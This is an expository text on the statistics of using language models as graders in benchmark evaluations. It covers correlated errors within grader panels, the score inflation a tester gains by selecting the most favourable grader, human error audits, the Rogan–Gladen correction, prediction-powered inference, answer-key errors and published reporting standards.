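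McNemar's test measures the evidence that two graders differ, but it is a poor measure of how much they differ. On the hints about the grading system, the graders disagreed on 313 items in one direction (b) and 230 in the other (c). The statistic is 12.7, which is clearly significant, but the gap is only 2.9 points. With thousands of items, even a trivial difference in strictness will be statistically significant.

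A tester also needs to know how often a grader's verdicts change when it is rerun. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The answers, the grader's version and its instructions stayed fixed, and the temperature was 0. A rerun moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of the prompts. If two graders disagree on a fifth of the items in a task like this, that may be no more disagreement than rerunning the first grader would produce. Yorke recommends repeating each set-up and reporting agreement on individual prompts along with the total score.

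### Why a range is not a margin of error

Young suggests wording such as "69.7%–82.6% depending on classifier stringency". Readers who skip the last words will probably mistake this range for a confidence interval. The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores are much narrower, at 68.8%–70.6% and 81.9%–83.3%. Ten times as many traces would narrow both intervals further, but the 13-point gap between the scores would remain.

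The ends of the range also depend on which graders the tester tried. A stricter prompt would lower the bottom, and a longer list of patterns would raise the top. The true value may lie outside the range, and here it is unclear which quantity that value would describe. The patterns detect whether a trace mentions the hint, while Sonnet judges whether the trace presents the hint as a reason, so a value between their results would measure neither.

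A trace can mention a hint without depending on it, or depend on it without mentioning it. The trace about the professor mentions the hint but doesn't present it as a reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, examined traces that never mention a hint that changed the answer. They replaced each trace with an ellipsis and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. In many of their settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%, so the reasoning had mattered even though it left out the hint. A further test showed that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never names it. A "no" from a mention grader therefore doesn't show that the trace is irrelevant to the answer.

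A range in an abstract is better than a single figure because it warns readers that the number depends on a choice, and Young states plainly that the gap reflects different definitions, not measurement error. Two labelled scores give the same warning in about the same space and also show which definition produced each number. They serve readers best if each grader measures one thing, so a tester interested in both mention and dependence should run a separate grader for each and avoid a hybrid like the two-stage grader.

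Ranges are more useful when the graders share a question and a rubric and nobody knows which grader is most accurate. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, graders based on DeepSeek and Qwen models marked the same work. Of 8,110 items that the DeepSeek grader passed, the Qwen grader failed 67. On a subset of 20 tasks, these two graders and an older one each ranked seven models, and the rankings correlated at 0.93 to 0.96. A narrow range here shows that the result does not depend on which of these graders is used, though they could all share an error.

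A range hides too much when one grader is much worse than the rest. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, had five model graders rank nine systems that people had also compared. Of the 36 pairs of systems, two graders reversed the human order for 2 pairs each, two for 6 each and one for 15. Reporting only the range, 2 to 15, would hide the fact that four of the five graders reversed 6 pairs or fewer. Listing all five results also lets readers see that the two cheaper models, Haiku and Flash-Lite, came closer to the human votes than two larger models from Anthropic.

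| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The graders answer different questions | A separate score for each, with its definition |
| They answer the same question, and nobody knows which is most accurate | Every grader's score, with the range as a summary |
| The tester needs one mark per answer, and labelled examples show that a vote is at least as accurate as the best grader | The vote, along with every grader's own score |

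Sometimes using several graders doesn't help. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) collected 11,012 comparisons of marketing ideas from 678 professionals and gave the same pairs to three model graders with three prompts each. The correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the grader, prompt and task. Part of the problem was that the models being ranked were nearly equal, since the best would beat the worst in only about 61% of comparisons. Bhat and colleagues recommend using graders from several vendors, reporting how much they vary, and taking a median rank or majority vote. They also conclude that these graders should not be used to select or rank models. A vote would not change that, because the graders barely track expert opinion.

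### Panels and shared errors

The case for a panel of graders goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Model graders are right more often than not on many tasks, but they tend to err on the same items.

The cost of shared errors follows from the variance of an average. If k graders have errors with the same variance v and an average correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of their average error is v × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k. Independent graders would reach the same variance with a smaller panel, whose size is:

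effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers as graders. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the graders' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent graders. Adding more equally correlated graders cannot raise the effective number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

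The panel's majority vote matched the majority human label on 72.0% of the items. In Kohli's simulation, independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine graders agreed on 319 items, and they differed from the human majority on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. People often disagreed about the labels too, but on the items where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine graders were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent graders.

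Models from different developers made correlated errors. The correlation was highest, at 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated on average than other pairs.

The best single grader matched or beat the panel on all three of Kohli's sentence datasets. It scored 71.8% against the panel's 72.0% on the first, and led by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. This seems to contradict a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues, which found that panels of small models outperform a single large one. Kohli explains that the earlier work compared panels with the average grader, which the panel also beats on the first dataset, where the average grader scored 67.5%. A tester needs labelled answers to find out which grader is best. Without them, a vote is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of choosing a bad one, though nine graders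 hardly reduce it more than five.

More capable graders share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight models with frontier models on pairs of responses where one was known to be better.

| Panel | Graders | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
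| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel has the highest effective number because frontier and small models rarely make the same mistakes, with an average error correlation of 0.07. But the panel of three frontier models was more accurate. Independence isn't enough by itself, since a grader that answered at random would also make independent errors. On a second dataset about safety, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the frontier panel.

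Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten graders each vote on 100 pairs of responses, a careless analyst treats the 1,000 votes as 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one part of their data. The difference between two systems was significant in 79% of the samples when every vote counted as independent, but in 52% when each pair of responses counted once. The problem varied by subject, affecting 28% of samples in the worst case and at most 2% in mathematics. Analysts can avoid it entirely by counting each question as one observation, however many graders marked it. Yang and colleagues also recommend publishing a panel's error correlation along with its size.

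A more refined alternative to an equal vote gives reliable graders more weight. In Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, the probability that grader k prefers model i to model j is:

σ( γₖ × (sᵢ − sⱼ) )

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the quality of the two models, γₖ is how sharply the grader responds to a difference in quality, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The method estimates all these values from the comparisons, without reference labels. In simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. Intervals computed by weighting all graders equally did so less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. But γₖ measures how well a grader fits the panel's overall ranking, which Xu and colleagues warn is not the same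 as being correct. If most of the graders share a preference, the method may give them more weight because of it.

### What a tester gains by picking the best grader

Running several graders also lets a tester publish only the most flattering score. Suppose each of k graders gives a model its true score plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Any grader named in advance then gives an unbiased score, but the highest of the k scores is biased upwards because the tester has selected the grader with the most favourable error.

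Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the example Smith and Winkler used to introduce the term in 2006. In the example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

Graders share some of their errors, and the shared part offers the tester nothing to choose from. If the correlation between the graders' errors is r, each error consists of a common part with variance r × s² and an individual part with variance (1 − r) × s². The common part moves all the scores equally, so only the individual part matters:

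expected gain = m × s × √(1 − r)

The factor m is the average maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two graders, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With s at 3 points, the expected gains are:

| Number of graders | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
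| 5 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |

A tester who tries five graders with a correlation of 0.5 and reports the highest score can therefore expect to gain about 2.5 points without any change in the model. That is twice the standard error of a score of 77% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, and the usual error bar does not include it. The correlation r refers to errors in the total score, so the figures that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured on single items cannot be used directly as r. If the tester publishes all the scores, however, readers can estimate the gain without knowing r or s separately. The standard deviation between the scores estimates s × √(1 − r), and multiplying it by m gives the approximate gain.

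The formula also shows a tradeoff in using varied graders. When their errors overlap less, comparing the graders reveals more of their mistakes, but the tester also has more room to pick the one with the most favorable results. Varied graders are a safeguard only if the tester commits to one of them beforehand or publishes all the results.

Applying one lenient grader to every model raises all the scores, which misleads only readers who compare them with scores from elsewhere. But a tester can also choose a grader that changes the gap between two models. Qwen3.5-27B leads OLMo-3.1-32B by 27 points under Young's two-stage grader but trails it by 12.7 under Sonnet. Each developer could publish a comparison that favours its own model using accurate numbers. This example doesn't show how often testers do this or whether disclosure discourages it.

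### A procedure

The following steps cost little once the answers are stored.

1. Define what a mark means and name a primary grader before seeing any results, with its version, prompt and settings. *Lie to Me* shows what can happen otherwise. Its main text calls Sonnet the primary grader, an appendix gives that title to the two-stage grader, and there was no preregistration. Because the paper reports both scores, readers can see the 12.9 points at stake.
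2. Run at least one grader of another kind on all the same answers. Changing the developer is not enough to make the errors independent, so the second grader should preferably work differently, for example a program alongside a language model, or people marking a sample. A different developer does help to expose favouritism. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), three Claude graders ranked a Qwen model above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only the Gemini grader reversed the order.
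3. Run the primary grader a second time, so that readers can compare its disagreement with other graders to its disagreement with itself.
4. Publish the score of every model from every grader, including any grader that the tester tried and dropped.
5. For each pair of graders, publish the table of yes and no verdicts, divided by type of question if the disagreement varies. Kappa and McNemar's test follow from it. The item-level marks are better still, because readers can use them to calculate error correlations.
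6. Keep the primary grader's score as the headline result. If the grader turns out to be faulty, publish its score anyway, next to the replacement's and the reason for the change.

Cost is rarely a good reason to skip a second grader. Young paid $48.99 for Sonnet to grade all 10,276 traces, or about half a cent each.

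## Auditing grading errors and correcting the score

Graders can agree with one another and still be wrong, so testers need to check them against an independent standard. In an error audit, people carefully label a sample of the answers, and the tester counts how often the grader's marks differ from those labels. The tester can then use these counts to correct the published score.

### Running the audit

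A false pass is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a false fail is a correct answer that it marks wrong. These errors shift a score in opposite directions, so the audit has to count each type separately for each model.

1. Split each model's answers into those the grader passed and those it failed, and draw a random sample from each group. A sample drawn without this split would contain few failed answers from a strong model.
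2. Hide the model's name and the grader's verdict from the people who label the sample. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls people towards it.
3. Have two people who know the subject label every answer independently. They should work out the solution before they look at the answer key, or they will repeat its mistakes.
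4. Record how often the two people agree, and then settle the disagreements by discussion or with a third person.
5. Publish the counts for each model, together with the size of each group.

The agreement rate from step 4 limits what the audit can show. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), two experts agreed on 89.3% of 84 recordings of AI agents using websites. A grader that matches one of these experts 89% of the time may be as good as the other expert.

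Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the grader passes 720 of them. The tester has people label 100 answers from each group.

| Grader's verdict | All answers | Labelled | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 720 | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| Fail | 280 | 100 | 12 | 88 |

The tester has to scale these counts up to the full groups. If 89% of the 720 passed answers and 12% of the 280 failed ones are correct, the model got about 674 questions right, for a score of 67.4% instead of 72%. The grader passed about 641 of those 674 correct answers, so its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it passes, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails, is 76%.

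Without the scaling, the table would give a sensitivity of 88% (89 of 101) and a specificity of 89% (88 of 99), and it would not show that the grader is lenient. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, which statisticians call verification bias. It arises whenever the rule for choosing which answers to check is related to whether they are correct. Sampling randomly within each group and then weighting by group size removes it.

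### How many answers to label

If a share e of the answers in a group have the wrong mark, the number of labels needed to estimate e to within a margin h, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 3.84 × e × (1 − e) / h²

| Expected error rate | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±3 points | Labels for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 | 457 |
| 10% | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 25% | 289 | 801 | 1,801 |

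These numbers apply separately to each verdict for each model, so an audit of five models at ±5 points with error rates near 10% needs about 1,400 labels. Even if 100 labels turn up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

The best way to divide labels among groups of answers depends on what the tester wants to measure. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, grouping its answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimated score was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when the number was proportional to group size. Proportional labeling is therefore better for a tester who only wants a corrected score, while equal numbers are better for one who also wants the error rate in a small group, such as a strong model's failed answers.

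### Deriving the correction

Readers who know a model's score and the grader's sensitivity and specificity for it can correct the score without seeing any answers. Let t be the true share of correct answers. The grader's passes include the correct answers it recognises, which are t × sensitivity of the total, and the wrong answers it lets through, which are (1 − t) × (1 − specificity). Therefore:

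observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. In the following example, applying the formula reverses the ranking of two models.

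| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 72% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Calculation | (0.72 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.70 | (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 |
| Corrected rate | 67.1% | 70.6% |

Model A loses its lead after correction because the grader passes 25% of A's wrong answers but only 10% of model B's. This could happen if A's mistakes are more plausible. Model B's score rises slightly because the grader wrongly fails more of B's answers than it wrongly passes.

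### Why the correction widens the uncertainty

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Model A's J is 0.70, so the correction multiplies any random error in its observed rate by 1 / 0.70, or 1.43. The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates with errors of their own. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of marked answers, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled correct and wrong answers, Lee and colleagues give a standard error equivalent to:

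√( p(1 − p)/n + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ) / J

With 1,000 marked answers per model and separate sets of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate the error rates, the correction raises model A's standard error from 1.4 to 3.6 points and model B's from 1.4 to 2.7. B's corrected lead of 3.4 points has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the two sets of marks are unrelated. The audit removes the support for A's lead, but it doesn't establish that B is better. Even if the tester knew the grader's error rates exactly, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, so determining which model is better would also require more questions.

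Model A's corrected score is also less precise than a score based only on human labels. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and the tester ignored the grader, the standard error would be 3.3 points. The audit in the first example has a smaller standard error, about 2.7 points, because its 200 labels come from the same 1,000 answers that the tester wants to score. The formula is most useful when the tester has no labels from the answers being scored, but its assumptions are also hardest to check in that case.

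### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unreliable when one of the error rates is estimated from too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used it to adjust the measured rate at which models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. On the film dataset MovieLens, the specificity estimate came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

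The sample also has to resemble the answers whose score the tester wants to correct. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated graders' error rates on a full test set and used them to correct scores on easier subsets of it. The correction was too large because the graders erred less often on the easier items than on the full set.

Lee and colleagues show that a grader's error rates measured on one model can be reused for others if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. Li tested this assumption on 35 coding agents that tried to fix 250 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified. Three graders saw the description of the fault and the proposed fix, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the software's tests. One of the graders, GPT-6 Sol, passed between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the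 agent. All three graders were more likely to pass failed fixes from more capable agents, even when the fixes were for the same faults.

Testers often use a grader to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Across 20 such pairs of versions, the differences estimated from three graders' uncorrected marks were off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version, the average error rose to 19.5 points, because the formula divides by J, which was small, and this magnified the mismatch between the two versions' error rates. Li's reference is imperfect, since a bad fix can pass the software tests and a good one can fail them, and people have not yet reviewed the fixes independently.

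Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the correction made a wrong conclusion look stronger. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the grader, it appeared 12.7 points worse. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends that testers report sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and the difference in J between the models. If J is low or differs widely, they should weaken their claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a better result.

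### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader to make them more precise. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

human score on the sample + λ × (grader's score on all answers − grader's score on the sample)

Suppose people mark 68% of a random sample correct. The grader passes 74% of that sample but only 72% of all the answers, so the sample was probably slightly easier than the full set. If the adjustment for this difference is given a weight of λ = 1, the estimate is 68 + (72 − 74) = 66%. A refinement, PPI++, sets λ to minimise the estimate's uncertainty. If the grader's marks are uninformative, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the score from the human labels alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable.

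Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen correction depend on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference requires labels for every model, from a representative sample of the answers to be scored. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers than the answers to be scored, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ is usually the safer choice for a tester who can label some of each model's answers.

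Neither method saves many human labels unless the grader is good at the task. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that model graders' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. At that level, prediction-powered inference can reduce the standard error by at most 4.3%. In Li's software experiment, it narrowed the confidence interval by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks.

Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of grader and graded model on each of two benchmarks. Even under ideal conditions, the Rogan–Gladen correction needed fewer human labels than human marking alone for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Lee and colleagues found no saving for any of seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but did find a saving for GPT-4.1 mini on the easier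 AlpacaEval benchmark. *The RAT* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, where thousands of noisy marks could not replace a modest number of human ones. Audits are therefore useful mainly for finding and removing bias, though they may sometimes save labels too.

### Why one agreement figure can mislead

As with the solar-cell questions, a grader can be right most of the time because most answers deserve the same mark. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of Choi and colleagues' MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so a grader that passed every answer would have been right that often. Claude Sonnet 5 graded these answers with 84% accuracy, which is only slightly better. Correcting its marks would have taken about four times as many human labels as marking the answers by hand. Readers can see this problem when a report gives the grader's sensitivity and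 specificity separately.

An overall figure can also combine easy and hard question types. In the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5's kappa without the reference answer was 0.557 overall, but at most 0.09 on questions about trends or comparisons between two materials.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) shows that correlations can mislead in a similar way. It studies best-of-n selection, in which a program generates several responses to a prompt and a grader picks one. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

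The overall correlation was higher mainly because some prompts get better responses than others, whichever model answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the grader's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Recognising these differences doesn't help to choose between four responses to the same prompt. Picking the highest-graded response achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

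Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, it achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1% on the same pairs. These pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raised the result somewhat. Landesberg notes that an overall correlation can still be suitable for comparing models across many prompts. An audit should therefore measure agreement on the decision the grades will support, such as choosing a response, ranking models or estimating a score.

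### RAND's test on biosecurity questions

Expert labels are most expensive in specialised fields, where testers also have the strongest reason to use a model grader. The research organisation RAND tested such graders on BioTAQ, a set of 48 open-ended biology questions that it keeps private because the material could be misused. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) treated the average mark from three doctoral-level biologists as correct and measured each grader's average distance from it as a percentage of the scale.

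| Grader | Whole rubric in one prompt | One rubric item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| Three people without expertise | 18.7% | not tested |

The best result came from GPT-4.1 with the experts' rubric in a single prompt. Having a model rewrite the rubric or optimise the prompt automatically did not improve on this result. Marking each rubric item separately seemed to help the smaller models, but most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default, with expert validation before use.

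GPT-4.1 also came closer to the experts than the three non-experts did, at less than a thousandth of the estimated cost. But when the analysis accounted for differences between individual graders, its advantage was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. The study is better evidence for replacing non-expert graders than for replacing biologists.

All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak model. Li's results suggest that graders may make different errors on more convincing answers, so a tester grading a frontier model on such questions would need a new audit. An average distance also doesn't show whether marks are too high or too low, which the tester needs to know to correct a score.

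### Errors in the answer key

A grader can follow its instructions and still give the wrong mark if the answer key is wrong. Errors in the key lower the scores of strong models most. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is right 60% of the time then scores 57%, and one that is right 98% of the time scores 93.1%. The stronger model loses 6.9 points in total, 4.9 of them because of errors in the key.

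Checking the questions on which models disagree with the answer key is an efficient way to look for errors in it. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and an automated program with web search checked 998 of them. It confirmed that the key was wrong for 238 (23.8%) and classified 653 as false alarms. The 23.8% is not the error rate of the benchmarks, because flagged questions are much more likely than others to have a wrong key, and nobody checked the questions on which most models agreed with it.

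In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts review answers marked wrong on six benchmarks and attribute each error to the model, the grader or the benchmark. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, only 4 of the 152 reviewed cases were errors by the model. On one of these, PHYBench, the program that compared formulas gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

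The researchers removed or repaired the flawed questions and graded new answers with a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 46.5% to 89.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, which put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead.

These corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. For four of the benchmarks, including these two, the experts reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This let them find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but not wrong answers that had been marked correct. The original and corrected scores also cover different sets of questions, because the number from Humanity's Last Exam fell from 202 to 116. A fair audit would include a random sample of the answers marked correct.

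Even new benchmarks written by experts may need changes to the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers asked for numerical answers so that a program, rather than a model grader, could compare them with the key. After the final runs, they found that two questions did not fully specify a convention, and they changed the key to accept answers that used the models' conventions.

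Correcting the answer key is reasonable, but it gives the tester another choice to make after seeing the results. On a 50-question test, each changed question can move a score by two percentage points. The tester should apply the new key to every model, publish the scores under both keys, and list each changed question with the reason.

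## What the published reporting standards ask for

Most published standards for reporting evaluations cover the benchmark and the prompt, but few cover how the tester extracted the answers or how often the grader was wrong.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of results that developers would display wherever people can obtain a model. Every Eval Ever, a data format launched in February 2026, stores the settings and results of individual runs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines records in that format with descriptions of benchmarks and models in a searchable website. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) covers only model graders and lists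 45 questions for anyone who uses one.

| Standard | Decoding settings | Extraction rule | Grader | Error audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Sampling parameters and token limits | No separate criterion | Model, modifications, instructions, sample prompt and repeats, with separate criteria for human graders | Whether the tester checked the grader, and the level of agreement |
| EvalCards | No field | No field | No field | No field |
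| Evaluation Cards, with Every Eval Ever | Temperature and generation cap as a minimum, with further fields for top-p, prompt template and reasoning | Not in the reproducibility check | Configuration of a model grader | A general heading for scoring and validation |
| LLJ Cards | Those of the grader | How the grader's output becomes a score | Family, version, size, date of access and all final prompts | Tests of validity and reliability, with metrics and baselines |

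The extraction column has the least in it, although the choice of extraction rule changed the score on one set of GSM8K answers by almost 36 points. STREAM comes closest to covering extraction from the tested model's answers. Its scoring criterion includes any detail that readers would not expect and that could meaningfully affect the results. McCaslin and colleagues add that the word "accuracy" may not be enough, and that a report may need to specify "exact match" or "quasi-exact match". A tester who considers extraction routine could still leave out the rule.

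The reproducibility check in Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, flags a result on an ordinary benchmark if the temperature or the generation cap is missing. Verma gives both for the stored GSM8K answers, so a report of any of the three scores would pass without naming the extraction rule. Reuel and colleagues describe these fields as a minimum and acknowledge that they leave out seeds and hardware. The check is useful for finding bad reports, but a score that passes it may not be reproducible.

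### STREAM's criteria for graders

Each STREAM criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and further requirements for the full point. Three criteria apply when a language model does the grading.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | The base model | Whether the tester fine-tuned or otherwise modified it, and how |
| The grading process | A brief description of the rubric, the instructions and the basis for the marks | A sample prompt, redacted if necessary, and whether the grader marked each answer several times, with the rule for combining the marks |
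| Validation | Whether the tester compared the grader with human experts, with another model grader or with neither, and the experts' number and qualifications | An agreement statistic and whether the comparison covered all the answers or a subset, or a brief explanation of why there was no comparison |

STREAM's grading criteria are more specific than anything in the general-purpose standards, but they leave out several details that identify a model grader. The minimum requirement is to name the grader, for example as "GPT-4o", without the exact version or the date, although STREAM requires the exact version of the model under test. No criterion mentions unreadable verdicts or specifically lists the grader's temperature.

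A tester can also earn full credit for validation by explaining why they did none, because STREAM rates the reporting and not the evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if the evaluation is badly flawed, provided that readers can tell that it is. A high STREAM score is therefore not evidence that the marks are correct.

The validation criterion also accepts a comparison with another model grader. Kohli found that graders from different developers often made the same mistakes, so this comparison is a weak substitute for human labels. In McCaslin and colleagues' example answer, three experts with doctorates in microbiology mark a random 10% of the responses, and their marks have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the marks, so it would not change if the grader gave every answer an extra point. To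 correct a score for leniency, readers need the grader's error rates in each direction.

STREAM is stronger on human graders. Its minimum requirements include the graders' qualifications and affiliations, the content of their instructions, whether the grading was blinded and whether agreement was high. For full credit, a report must also give the number of graders, how they were recruited, how many marked each answer, how they settled disagreements and a statistic for their agreement. The criteria of Mei and colleagues do not cover blinding.

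Other criteria require a report to describe who wrote the answer key and, for full credit, any independent check of it. The report should disclose the number of refusals if they affected the results, and it must include an uncertainty measure and the number of runs. All of this has to be in the model report itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find the evidence in one place. A developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

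### A short card and a long questionnaire

EvalCards are short, unlike LLJ Cards. An EvalCard lists the languages and types of input and output that the developer tested. For each benchmark, it gives the ability tested, the metric, the score from prompting without worked examples, and any score from another prompting method. A free-text footnote can hold anything else. Dhar and colleagues keep the card short so that small organisations can fill it in and people without technical training can read it.

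The sample card in *EvalCards* (2025), for the open-weight model OLMo 2 7B Instruct, shows what the short format leaves out. It gives a GSM8K score of 85.1 by exact match, with eight worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but no generation cap or extraction rule. It also gives a win rate of 29.1 on AlpacaEval 2, where a model grader picks the better of two responses, but doesn't name the grader. Readers have to assume that the developer used the benchmark's defaults. Another version of the paper asks developers to make the underlying prompts available and suggests linking to evaluation code in the footnotes, which would fill some of the gaps.

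LLJ Cards covers graders in much more detail. Chehbouni and colleagues object to papers that name the grader only as "ChatGPT" or as an "off-the-shelf" model, since the developer may change or withdraw the model without notice. They ask for the version and date of access, the full text of every final prompt and the steps that turn the grader's output into a score. They also ask which models, prompts and configurations the tester tried while developing the grader, what the results were, whether the criteria changed afterwards and why the tester stopped. STREAM has no equivalent for graders, and its nearest criterion concerns alternative conditions for the model under test.

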